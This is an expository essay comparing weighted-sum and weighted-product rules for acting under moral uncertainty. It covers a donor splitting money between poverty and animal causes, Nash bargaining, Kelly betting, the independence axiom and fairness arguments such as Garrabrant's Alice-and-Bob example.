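# Aggregating moral views by a weighted product instead of a weighted sum: proportional splits, the independence axiom and exploitability

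## Two ways to combine moral views: adding and multiplying

People can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what is right. Someone might know how hens live on farms, for example, but not how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they disagree about how a person who has it should act. Many of their proposals score each option by every moral theory the person takes seriously, then combine the scores. One way to combine them is to add them, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. Another is to multiply them. The two methods often recommend different actions, and multiplying violates a standard axiom of rational choice.

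Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like splitting their giving in proportion to their confidence in different moral theories.

### One donor, two views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor, James, who could spend a fixed budget on fighting poverty or on animal welfare. He knows what the money would achieve in each case, but not how much one kind of good is worth relative to the other. One theory he takes seriously gives animal suffering little weight and makes the poverty work enormously better, while another makes the animal work enormously better.

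Suppose James has 100,000 dollars and is 60% confident in the first theory and 40% confident in the second. A *moral view* is any moral theory or outlook in which he has some confidence, and his *credence* in a view is that confidence written as a number between 0 and 1. His credence is therefore 0.6 in the poverty view and 0.4 in the animal view. Suppose also that, on each view, only its own cause matters, and every extra thousand dollars given to that cause does the same amount of good.

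The *satisfaction* of a view is how well an option does by that view's own standards, measured from a level called the *zero point*. For James, each view's zero point is the situation in which its cause gets nothing, so a grant of 30,000 dollars to animal work gives the animal view a satisfaction of 30.

### The two rules

The weighted-sum rule multiplies each view's score by James's credence in that view and adds up the results. He should choose the option with the highest

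$$\sum_i p_i u_i$$

where $p_i$ is his credence in view $i$ and $u_i$ is the option's score on that view. (If the option's results depend on chance, $u_i$ is the expected score.) Philosophers know the rule as "maximize expected choiceworthiness", and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it the most popular theory in the field. It treats not knowing which moral view is right exactly as expected utility theory treats not knowing whether it will rain.

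The product rule takes each view's expected satisfaction, raises it to the power of James's credence in the view, and multiplies. He should choose the option with the highest

$$\prod_i \left(E[u_i] - d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the view's zero point and $E$ is the expectation over ordinary factual chance, such as whether a vaccine will work. Since the credences add up to 1, this is a weighted geometric mean. An option that leaves any view below its zero point is out of the running, just as a bargainer would refuse a deal worse than no deal at all.

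A lopsided grant gives 90,000 dollars to poverty and 10,000 to animals, and an even grant gives 50,000 to each. The weighted sum is $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 10 = 58$ for the lopsided grant and 50 for the even one, so adding favours the lopsided grant. The product is $90^{0.6} \times 10^{0.4} \approx 37.4$ for the lopsided grant and 50 for the even one, so multiplying favours the even grant.

The weighted sum is highest when James gives everything to poverty, because every thousand dollars he moves there from animals gains 0.6 and loses 0.4. That option has a weighted sum of 60, but its product is $100^{0.6} \times 0^{0.4} = 0$. Under the product rule, an option that leaves any view at its zero point loses to one that lifts every view above zero, however small the credence in the view left at zero.

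Logarithms show where the difference comes from. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the exponents come down as multipliers:

$$\log \prod_i \left(E[u_i] - d_i\right)^{p_i} = \sum_i p_i \log\left(E[u_i] - d_i\right)$$

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the option with the highest product also has the highest credence-weighted sum of logarithms. The product rule is therefore an adding rule that uses the logarithm of satisfaction instead of satisfaction itself. A logarithm grows by the same amount with every doubling, so raising the animal grant from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars counts as much as raising it from 40,000 to 80,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this as a kind of risk aversion about morality. The rule favours options that do tolerably on every view over options that do very well on one and badly on another.

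Because credences are used as exponents, the result also doesn't depend on how James counts his views. Suppose he decides that the animal view is two views with identical verdicts, and divides his credence of 0.4 into 0.3 and 0.1. The product stays the same, because $x^{0.3} \times x^{0.1} = x^{0.4}$. The weighted sum is also unaffected by the split. The simpler policy of following whichever view has the highest credence can be affected, since a view divided in two may no longer have the highest credence.

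### What each rule needs to know

Moral views don't come with a natural unit of measurement. The same is true of people's preferences. As Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, explain, one can multiply all of a person's utilities by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, and the new numbers represent the same preferences as the old. The choice of unit and the choice of zero are both free. The weighted sum is sensitive to the unit and the product to the zero, as James's two grants show when the animal view's numbers change:

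| | Sum, lopsided grant | Sum, even grant | Product, lopsided grant | Product, even grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 58 | 50 | 37.4 | 50 |
| Animal view in units a tenth the size | 94 | 230 | 93.9 | 125.6 |
| Animal view's zero point 100 lower | 98 | 90 | 97.5 | 77.6 |

With units a tenth the size, the animal view's satisfactions become 100 and 500 instead of 10 and 50. This reverses the weighted sum's ranking, although the view itself hasn't changed. Both weighted products grow by the same factor, $10^{0.4} \approx 2.51$, so their order stays the same. In general, multiplying a view's satisfactions by a constant $c$ multiplies every option's product by $c^{p_i}$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

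The LessWrong post *unpacking geometric rationality* illustrates this with Alice, who earns dollars, and Bob, who earns yen. Maximizing the sum of their pay requires an exchange rate, but maximizing the product does not. The product is in "dollar-yen", which is a meaningless unit, but amounts in that unit can still be compared to find the largest.

The exchange rate between moral views is hard to find. James would need to know how many units of good on the poverty view equal one unit on the animal view, and some philosophers doubt that such comparisons are meaningful. One response is to construct a common scale, for instance by rescaling each view's scores so that all the views have the same range or variance across the options.

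The last row of the table moves the animal view's zero point down by 100, as if the right baseline were much worse than an empty animal budget, such as a project that actively harms animals. The animal view's satisfactions rise from 10 and 50 to 110 and 150. Both sums rise by 40, so the gap between them stays at 8. But the ranking by product reverses, because 110 to 150 is a far smaller proportional gain than 10 to 50. The product rule therefore needs a principled way to set each view's zero point, and philosophers dispute how to do that.

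*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) describes how far these needs determine the rule when everyone has equal weight. Suppose a ranking of outcomes for a group treats individuals alike, respects unanimous preferences, ignores anyone the choice doesn't affect, and never counts it as a loss when the gap between two people narrows and their total stays the same. Under mild technical conditions, the only such ranking that never changes when a person's zero is shifted is the ranking by sums. The only one that never changes when a person's utility is rescaled is the ranking by products. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore depends largely on which piece of information James thinks he can get.

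### Chance, and the independence axiom

Many real options are gambles, and the standard theory of choice among gambles comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
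- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two options does not change which of them the agent prefers.

Independence requires that, for any prospects A, B and C and any probability $p$ above zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers $pA + (1-p)C$ to $pB + (1-p)C$.

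Suppose Ana would rather spend the weekend at the coast than in the mountains. She has to book today, and there is a 30% chance that her employer will call her in to work, which would cancel either trip. Under the independence axiom, she should still book the coast, because the chance of having to work is the same whichever trip she books. The product rule can violate this axiom even when every moral view it combines satisfies the axiom.

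When outcomes depend on chance, the order of operations can matter. An *ex ante* method takes each view's expectation over chance and then combines the views. An *ex post* method combines the views in each final outcome and then takes the expectation. The order makes no difference for the weighted sum, but it does for the product, as an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. The example has two equally likely states of the world and two moral views, each with a credence of one half and a zero point at 0. Option *a* gives the two views satisfactions of 2 and 1 in one state, and 1 and 2 in the other. Option *b* gives them 2 and 1 in both states.

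The weighted sum is 1.5 for both options. The ex ante product favors option *a*, which has an expected satisfaction of 1.5 on each view and so a product of 1.5. Option *b* has 2 on one view and 1 on the other, for a product of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. (The manuscript prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.) The ex post product of option *a* is 1.41 in each state, so its average is also 1.41 and the two options tie.

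One good reason to define the product rule ex ante, as above, is that it then satisfies *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that if one option has a higher expected satisfaction than another on every view, the agent should not choose the other. The ex ante product satisfies this because larger factors make a larger product. The ex post product can violate this principle. Suppose James can choose between a coin toss that sends all 100,000 dollars to one cause or the other, and a safe scheme that delivers 40,000 to each and loses the rest in fees. On each view, the toss has an expected satisfaction of 50 and the safe scheme 40. But however the coin lands, one view ends up with nothing, so the ex post product of the toss is 0 and James would have to take the safe scheme. The ex post version does satisfy independence, because it assigns one number to each final outcome and takes the expectation of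 those numbers, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require.

### Where the product came from

The product was first used to solve a bargaining problem. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which deal two people should expect to reach when they could both gain by cooperating in more than one way. He set each person's utility to zero if they didn't cooperate and left the units arbitrary. He then assumed that the two would not settle on a deal if another was better for both, that a symmetrical situation would lead to a symmetrical deal, and that removing deals they would not have chosen would not change the outcome. The only solution that satisfies these assumptions is the deal that maximizes the product $u_1 u_2$.

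The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the highest product sits at (1, 1). No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the deal at (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two people and has (1, 1) in the middle of one side. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require choosing (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points leaves (1, 1) in place, so it is also the solution to the original problem.

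Bargaining theorists call the assumption about removing deals "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It concerns which options are available, so it is a different condition from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so if their utilities were in the same unit, a rule that maximized the sum would leave the ball with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Maximizing the product gives a more even split with a slightly smaller total.

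The same article also states the independence axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had not stated. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*, credit Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak with stating it first. Nash assumed it for each bargainer separately and did not ask whether the pair, taken as one agent, would satisfy it.

Nash's solution gives the two sides equal weight. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972, and Ehud Kalai in 1977, gave justifications for a version with unequal exponents, which is the form needed to weight moral views by credence. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used the product to rank all the outcomes open to a society, rather than just to pick one deal. This ranking method is the Nash social welfare function. According to Gonczarowski and Segev, Kaneko and Nakamura measured everyone's gains from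 a state that is among the worst imaginable for all, such as the death of every member of the society.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral views as the bargainers. They knew of no earlier attempt to apply bargaining theory to moral uncertainty. In the 2019 manuscript, they tentatively judged this approach inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum, but in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2024) call it an open question which of the two is better.

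A separate line of work started in November 2022, when the mathematician Scott Garrabrant published a series of posts on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title as the name for a family of techniques that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, which is the product rule's formula with any probabilities as the exponents. The family includes Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a method of sizing bets to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth. In a post titled "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", Garrabrant rejects independence, one of the standard axioms.

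## Why the product rule splits resources in proportion to credence, and how far it resembles Kelly betting

The even grant has a higher product than the lopsided one, but James can do slightly better by giving 60,000 dollars to poverty and 40,000 to animals. The product is then $60^{0.6} \times 40^{0.4} \approx 51.0$, against 50 for the even grant and 49.9 for a 70/30 split. No division has a higher product, and the shares equal his credences.

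### Deriving the split

Let $x_i$ be the fraction of the budget that goes to view $i$'s cause. James's satisfactions are proportional to these fractions, so the product rule tells him to maximize

$$\sum_i p_i \log x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 1$$

Adding a small amount to a view's share $x_i$ raises $\log x_i$ by $1/x_i$ times that amount, so the whole expression rises by $p_i/x_i$ times that amount. If this ratio were higher for one view than for another, James could improve the result by moving money to the view with the higher ratio. At the best division, the ratio is therefore the same for every view, so the shares are proportional to the credences. Since both add up to 1, $x_i = p_i$. At an even split, for example, the ratio is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ for poverty and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for animals, so money should move to poverty. At 60/40, both ratios are 1.

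The weighted sum, by contrast, is highest when everything goes to poverty. With a different exchange rate between the views, it can be highest when everything goes to animals, but a split is never better than both extremes. If each unit of good on the animal view counted double, giving a fraction $x$ to poverty would produce a sum of $0.6x + 0.8(1-x)$, which is highest when poverty gets nothing. If each unit counted for exactly 1.5, every division would tie.

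Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call James's case "splitting the pot" and report anecdotally that many people in his position feel a strong pull towards dividing the money. Maximizing the weighted sum can also lead to a split if each extra dollar to a cause does less good than the last, but the split will match the credences only if returns diminish at exactly the right rate, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note. That would happen if the good done on each view were the logarithm of the money spent, because the weighted sum would then be the same expression that the product rule maximizes.

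Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 gives the result in a more general form. Suppose two moral views disagree about which of two options is better, the agent can choose any mixture of the two, and each view's zero point is its worst available result. The product rule then picks the mixture whose proportions are the agent's credences. To see why, let the mixture contain a fraction $\lambda$ of the option that view 1 favours, let $a$ be the gap between the best and worst results on view 1, and let $b$ be the same gap on view 2. The satisfactions are $\lambda a$ and $(1-\lambda)b$, so with credence $p$ in view 1 the product is

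$$a^{p}\, b^{1-p} \times \lambda^{p} (1-\lambda)^{1-p}$$

The part containing $a$ and $b$ is the same for every mixture, so the peak is at $\lambda = p$ however large either gap is.

The product rises steadily as the mixture approaches this peak from either side, so an agent who can't reach the peak should go as near to it as possible. This explains the last row of the earlier table, where the animal view's zero point was 100 lower. Poverty's satisfaction is $x$ and the animal view's is $200 - x$, so there are 200 units to divide and the peak is at 60% of 200, or 120. James has only 100 to give, so he should give all of it to poverty.

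The proportional result depends on using the logarithm. If James maximized the credence-weighted sum of square roots instead, poverty would get 69% of the money and animals 31%, even though he has 40% credence in the animal view. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) studies the same choice for a group of people who pool their donations. Its rule multiplies everyone's utilities together, each raised to the power of that person's contribution. If the people who put in 40% of the money care only about certain projects, those projects get at least 40% of the spending. The paper cites a proof by Anna Bogomolnaia and colleagues that, among rules that maximize a weighted sum of some function of utility, only the logarithmic one gives this kind of guarantee.

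A group can receive more than its guaranteed share. Suppose James had a credence of 0.3 in a view that values only poverty work, 0.3 in one that values only animal work, and 0.4 in one that values both equally. Every division is equally good on the last view, so the product rule splits the money evenly between the two causes. Each single-cause view gets 50% for its cause, although James's credence in it is only 0.3.

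### Kelly betting

Brandl and colleagues point out that the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, maximizes the same formula. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, introduced it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire while the bookmakers are still taking bets. The gambler has an advantage and must decide how much to stake on each game.

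Suppose a gambler has 100 dollars, can bet on a coin at even odds, and knows that it lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything each time maximizes the expected amount of money, which grows by a fifth with every bet. But after ten such bets the gambler has a 0.6% chance of holding 102,400 dollars and is otherwise broke. Now suppose the gambler always stakes the same fraction $f$ of current wealth. Each win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and each loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Over many bets about 60% will win, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by about

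$$0.6 \log(1+f) + 0.4 \log(1-f)$$

The two multipliers always add up to 2, so this is James's budget problem with a budget of 2 instead of 1. The solution is 1.2 and 0.8, which means staking 20% of wealth, or 20 dollars on the first bet. The gambler's wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Staking 40% each time would slowly shrink it, even though every bet is favourable.

Kelly betting is usually justified by its long-run results. Kelly showed that in an endless series of bets, a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

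Garrabrant derives the same 20-dollar bet without appealing to the long run. Before the coin lands, the bettor has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Garrabrant treats each as owning a share of the money equal to its probability, so the heads-self owns 60 dollars and the tails-self owns 40. Each bets its whole share on its own outcome. The two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. If the coin lands heads, the bettor has 120 dollars, which is the heads-self's 60 doubled. If it lands tails, the bettor has 80.

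When two people with equal money bet this way, their combined net bet is the same as that of one person who has their total money and averages their credences. Garrabrant adds a friend who also has 100 dollars but thinks tails is 90% likely, and so stakes 80 on tails. The pair's net bet is 60 dollars on tails. A third bettor, Marge, has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. She therefore considers tails 65% likely and puts 130 dollars on tails and 70 on heads, which is the same net bet as the pair's. If all three had instead staked everything on the outcome they thought likelier, the pair's bets would have cancelled out, while Marge would have bet 200 dollars on tails.

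Marge's bet still matches the other two bettors' combined bet after the first toss. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has 120 dollars, the friend has 20 and Marge has 140. The first bettor had given heads six times the probability the friend had, so Marge now thinks the first bettor is six times as likely as the friend to be right. The first bettor also has six times the friend's wealth. On the next toss Marge stakes 8 dollars on heads. The first bettor stakes 24 on heads and the friend stakes 16 on tails, for a net 8 on heads.

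Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this in general for a market in which everyone bets this way. The market price $p_m$ equals the average of the bettors' probabilities for the event, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p_m$, where $p_i$ is the probability that bettor gave it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would multiply the credence in each bettor's opinion by the same factor.

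The first half of this carries over to moral views. Suppose another donor also has 100,000 dollars, but a credence of 0.1 in the poverty view and 0.9 in the animal view. Under the product rule she gives 10,000 dollars to poverty and 90,000 to animals. Together she and James give 70,000 and 130,000, which is what a single donor with 200,000 dollars and their average credences would give, so pooling their money doesn't change what each cause receives. Pooling can change this under the weighted sum. With the views' units as they stand, James would give everything to poverty and she would give everything to animals, but the single donor would give all 200,000 dollars to animals.

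### When the shares are not proportional

In the cases so far, whatever one view gains, the other loses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a case with a good compromise. One option gives two views satisfactions of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives both 0.7. For James, the third might be a project against a disease that harms both people and livestock. The product rule ranks the compromise above every other option and every mixture for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7, so James's exact credences within that range make no difference to what he does.

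The limits of the range come from comparing one view's gain with the other's loss. Moving from the compromise towards the poverty view's favourite option raises that view's satisfaction by 0.3 for every 0.7 that the animal view loses. Both views start at 0.7, so the move raises the weighted product only if $0.3p > 0.7(1-p)$, where $p$ is the credence in the poverty view. This requires a credence above 0.7.

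If the two views' scores are in comparable units, the weighted sum chooses the compromise over the same range of credences, so wanting compromise isn't by itself a reason to prefer the product. The rules differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8 in the poverty view, the weighted sum switches entirely to that view's favourite, while the product rule moves only a third of the way there from the compromise, giving satisfactions of 0.8 for the poverty view and about 0.47 for the animal view. The weighted sum's range also depends on the units. If the animal view's scores are multiplied by 10, the range becomes credences in the poverty view from about 0.81 to about 0.96.

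Something similar happens in betting when the bookmaker takes a cut. Suppose a winning dollar earns 95 cents instead of a full dollar. If the heads-self still bets 60 dollars and the tails-self 40, the bettor ends up with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. Both selves would do better to cancel their opposing bets and stop paying the bookmaker for them, which leaves a gain for them to divide. Garrabrant has them divide it by Nash bargaining, with having no money as the zero point. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the formula for the resulting stake: at odds of $b$ to 1 and probability $p$, the bettor should stake the fraction

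$$\frac{bp - (1-p)}{b} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.4}{0.95} \approx 0.179$$

The bettor stakes about 17.90 dollars, all on heads, and ends up with 117 dollars after heads or about 82 after tails.

The split can also differ from the credences when satisfaction isn't linear in money. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor with a credence of 0.6 in a view that favours global health and 0.4 in a view that favours future generations. The health view is risk-averse, so its score is the square root of health's share of the money, while the other view's score is linear in its own share. If each view's zero point is its worst result, the product rule gives health about 43% of the money instead of 60%. If the zero point is instead the view's expected score from a lottery in which one view, chosen with probability equal to its credence, decides how to spend all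 the money, health gets about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk should affect its share, and counts this against the product rule.

The objection works against the product rule as a way of dividing money. In terms of satisfaction, though, the rule still gives a guarantee. Let $u_i$ be the satisfactions at the option it chooses, and $v_i$ the satisfactions at any other available option. If the agent can mix options, moving a small fraction $t$ of the way from the first to the second changes the credence-weighted sum of logarithms by about $t \sum_i p_i (v_i - u_i)/u_i$. No move can improve on the best option, so this change is never positive, and since the credences add up to 1,

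$$\sum_i p_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} \le 1$$

Now suppose the other option is the best one on view $i$, giving that view a satisfaction of $M_i$. If the zero points are low enough that no satisfaction is negative, the term for view $i$ can't exceed 1, so $u_i \ge p_i M_i$. A view with a credence of 0.4 therefore gets at least 40% of its maximum satisfaction. In Lloyd's case with the zero points at the worst results, the health view gets about 65% of its maximum and the other view about 57%. In the compromise case, both get 70%.

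### Where the analogy fails

A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm is a fixed function of wealth, the bettor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer and satisfies the independence axiom, as Garrabrant conceded in the comments on the post that rejects the axiom. The product rule violates the axiom because it takes an expectation inside the logarithm as well as outside it.

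The difference shows when the bettor randomizes. Suppose the bettor with 100 dollars draws lots, with a 60% chance of staking everything on heads and a 40% chance of staking it all on tails. The heads-self can expect 120 dollars and the tails-self 80, just as with the 20-dollar bet. If the two selves are bargaining over expected money, the lottery and the bet are equally good, just as a suitably weighted coin flip and a split are equally good for James under the product rule. But the lottery has a 48% chance of leaving the bettor with nothing, so a Kelly bettor would never accept it. Garrabrant's account of the selves therefore agrees with Kelly betting only if the bettor doesn't randomize, and a bettor who can choose any stake has no need to.

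Kelly's reason for using the logarithm doesn't carry over to moral views either. He used it because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how much the gambler values money. That reasoning requires the gambler to reinvest his winnings. Kelly gives the example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. Such a man should maximize his expected winnings each week.

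Neither long-run argument tells James how to combine his moral views. A donor's position looks more like that of the man with one dollar a week than the gambler's, since money given to a charity doesn't come back as a larger budget for next year. But the long-run case for the weighted sum relies on wins and losses averaging out over separate games, and James's mistakes would not average out, because if the poverty view is correct this year, it is correct every year. No event ever settles the bet between his views either, so nothing moves resources from the mistaken views to the correct one the way the coin moved money from the friend to the first bettor.

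Even for money, the long-run argument doesn't show that everyone should follow the Kelly rule. The economist Paul Samuelson argued against that conclusion for decades. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, Samuelson (2011) rejects the idea that maximizing the expected logarithm at each step will roughly maximize a person's expected utility if the series of bets is long enough. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth is a counterexample. Facing the same coin at even odds, this person does best to stake about 38% of their wealth each time. That stake is best for any number of bets, because the square root of a product is the product of the square roots.

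A Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than this person if they bet for long enough. Samuelson grants this in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, first published in 1979), but adds that the loser in the race is "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". To this person, the rare runs in which the larger stakes pay off are worth enough to make up for usually finishing behind.

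In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory but still recommends Kelly betting for many practical uses. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average return of 14% on the money staked. Half of the Kelly bettors ended with more than 17 times their starting wealth, but 130 of the 1,000 made no profit, and the unluckiest lost 98% of their money. Whether that range of results is acceptable depends on the bettor's attitude to risk.

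Garrabrant's argument about selves avoids these difficulties because it applies to a single bet. The guarantee of proportional representation still holds for moral views. In one choice, with no repetition and no payout, each view gets at least a share of its highest possible satisfaction equal to its credence. The argument assumes that a hypothesis can own a share of the agent's resources, and Lloyd's intuitions support this only for moral hypotheses. He reports that his intuition in favour of proportional splitting holds up much better on reflection when the uncertainty is about morality than when it is about facts. He notes that people also divide their money across possible facts, but in ways that look like mistakes. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund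 do the reverse.

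## The case for the product rule: fairness between moral views

The product rule gives each view at least its share, but it violates the independence axiom. Its defenders don't dispute this. Garrabrant argues that the rule violates independence because it is fair, and that an axiom that rules out fairness is the wrong standard for combining conflicting views.

The rule satisfies the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as long as no option leaves a view below its zero point. Every option then has a product, so James can rank them all, and a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the product. The rule violates independence only when James gives weight to views that disagree. If he were certain of the poverty view, its exponent would be 1 and the animal view's 0, so he would maximize expected satisfaction on the poverty view, which satisfies all four axioms.

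### A lottery that beats both of its prizes

Suppose James can't split his money, because each charity needs the full 100,000 dollars to buy a building. A view has a satisfaction of 1 if its charity gets the building and 0 otherwise. Buying the poverty charity's building scores $1^{0.6} \times 0^{0.4} = 0$, and buying the animal charity's building also scores 0. But a lottery with a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second gives the views expected satisfactions of 0.6 and 0.4, so it scores

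$$0.6^{0.6} \times 0.4^{0.4} \approx 0.51$$

Independence doesn't allow this. The two buildings tie, so James doesn't prefer the poverty building to the animal building. Under the axiom, mixing a 40% chance of the animal building into both options shouldn't change that. But mixing it into the poverty building produces the lottery, which scores 0.51, while the animal building stays the same and still scores 0.

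An expected utility maximizer never prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities, which can't be higher than the highest of those utilities.

The violation occurs even without the zeros. If James can divide his budget, giving 90,000 dollars to poverty and 10,000 to animals scores 37.4, and the reverse split scores 24.1. A coin toss between the two splits gives each view an expected satisfaction of 50, so the toss scores 50, higher than either split.

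The lottery over the buildings is fair only in the chances it gives, since one view always ends up with nothing. Someone who cares only about fair results can use the ex post product and keep the independence axiom. The case against the axiom depends on the idea that a fair chance is worth something even to the side that loses.

### Alice and Bob

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to buy a house and live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes, and to move to Atlanta if it doesn't.

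Garrabrant's story has no numbers, but invented ones show how the product rule leads to this plan. In this example, California gives Bob a satisfaction of 10 and Alice a satisfaction of 2, and the table lists the other values. Alice and Bob have equal weights, so leaving out the exponents doesn't change the ranking.

| | Bob | Alice | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
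| Boston | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.4 | 2.4 | 20.16 | 10.8 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 9 | 2 | 18 | 11 |

The weighted product ranks Boston above Atlanta when there is no chance of California. Mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options reverses that ranking, which violates the independence axiom. The weighted sum ranks Boston higher in both cases.

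The product depends on proportional changes in satisfaction, and a chance of going to California alters those proportions. Without that chance, choosing Atlanta instead of Boston cuts Bob's satisfaction by 60% and doubles Alice's, which multiplies the product by $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. With an 80% chance of California, making Atlanta the fallback lowers Bob's expected satisfaction by only about 7%, from 9 to 8.4, and raises Alice's by 20%. The rule counts Bob's expected gain from California as if he had already received it, even though the fallback matters only if he doesn't get it. With these numbers, Atlanta becomes the better fallback under the rule once the chance of California exceeds one in eight.

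Allowing lotteries wouldn't remove the effect. If California weren't a possibility, the best plan would be a lottery that gives Boston a two-thirds chance, for a product of about 10.7. If there is an 80% chance of California, the best fallback is Atlanta for certain.

Suppose the employer then turns Bob down. If the couple reconsidered as though California had never been possible, they would choose Boston. Garrabrant thinks they should still go to Atlanta, because their preference for fairness includes what would have happened if Bob had received the offer. They should go even if they never discussed a fallback, since they can ask what they would have agreed to beforehand. Garrabrant adds that keeping to the plan stops anyone from exploiting them.

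One reader objected that both spouses would do better with a kind of insurance, in which Bob gets his way and compensates Alice. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer satisfaction at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum and compensate each other afterwards. The example is about where to spend a lifetime because compensation for that is hard to arrange. This limits the argument, because when James can divide his budget, he can compensate one view for what he does for the other. The conflict with independence therefore matters most when his options are large and indivisible.

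A choice of career can work the same way. Suppose James can work for an animal charity, which scores 2 on the poverty view and 4 on the animal view, or for a poverty charity, which scores 5 and 2. He also has an 80% chance of an offer to run a large vaccination programme, which scores 10 and 2. These numbers are the same as the couple's, but James's credences are 0.6 in the poverty view and 0.4 in the animal view. The product rule would favour the poverty charity by 3.47 to 2.64 if he had no chance of the larger job, but it favours the animal charity as a fallback by 5.09 to 4.93. Garrabrant used a couple to make the wish for fairness easier to see, but thinks one person can reasonably treat different kinds of preference the same way. Whether moral views have claims on James as spouses do on each other is a separate question.

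The LessWrong essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that economies may also violate independence, an idea it credits to Garrabrant. People who worry about a drought spend money preparing for it, so they have less to spend if the rain comes. A chance of drought can therefore change what the economy produces in a wet year. The essay calls economies a "maybe-example" of something that gains power to achieve results without maximizing a fixed utility function. The example suggests that a system can break the axiom and still work well, but it doesn't show that breaking the axiom is fair, since a market can be very unfair.

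### Tossing a coin between equal claims

The argument from fairness is much older than Garrabrant's posts. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used it against Harsanyi, who had assumed that society's preferences satisfy independence and argued that social welfare must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Diamond imagined a government with one indivisible good to give and two people who have equal claims to it. The government could choose one of them or toss a coin. He thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

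In Segal's lecture slides *Randomization and Fairness*, the good is a kidney worth 1 to whichever of two patients receives it. Total utility is 1 whoever gets the kidney. A coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of a half, so the total is still 1, and a rule that adds utilities doesn't favor the toss. With equal weights, the product is 0 if either patient gets the kidney for certain and a half if a coin is tossed. Diamond's coin toss is therefore the same kind of lottery as the one between James's two buildings, but with equal weights.

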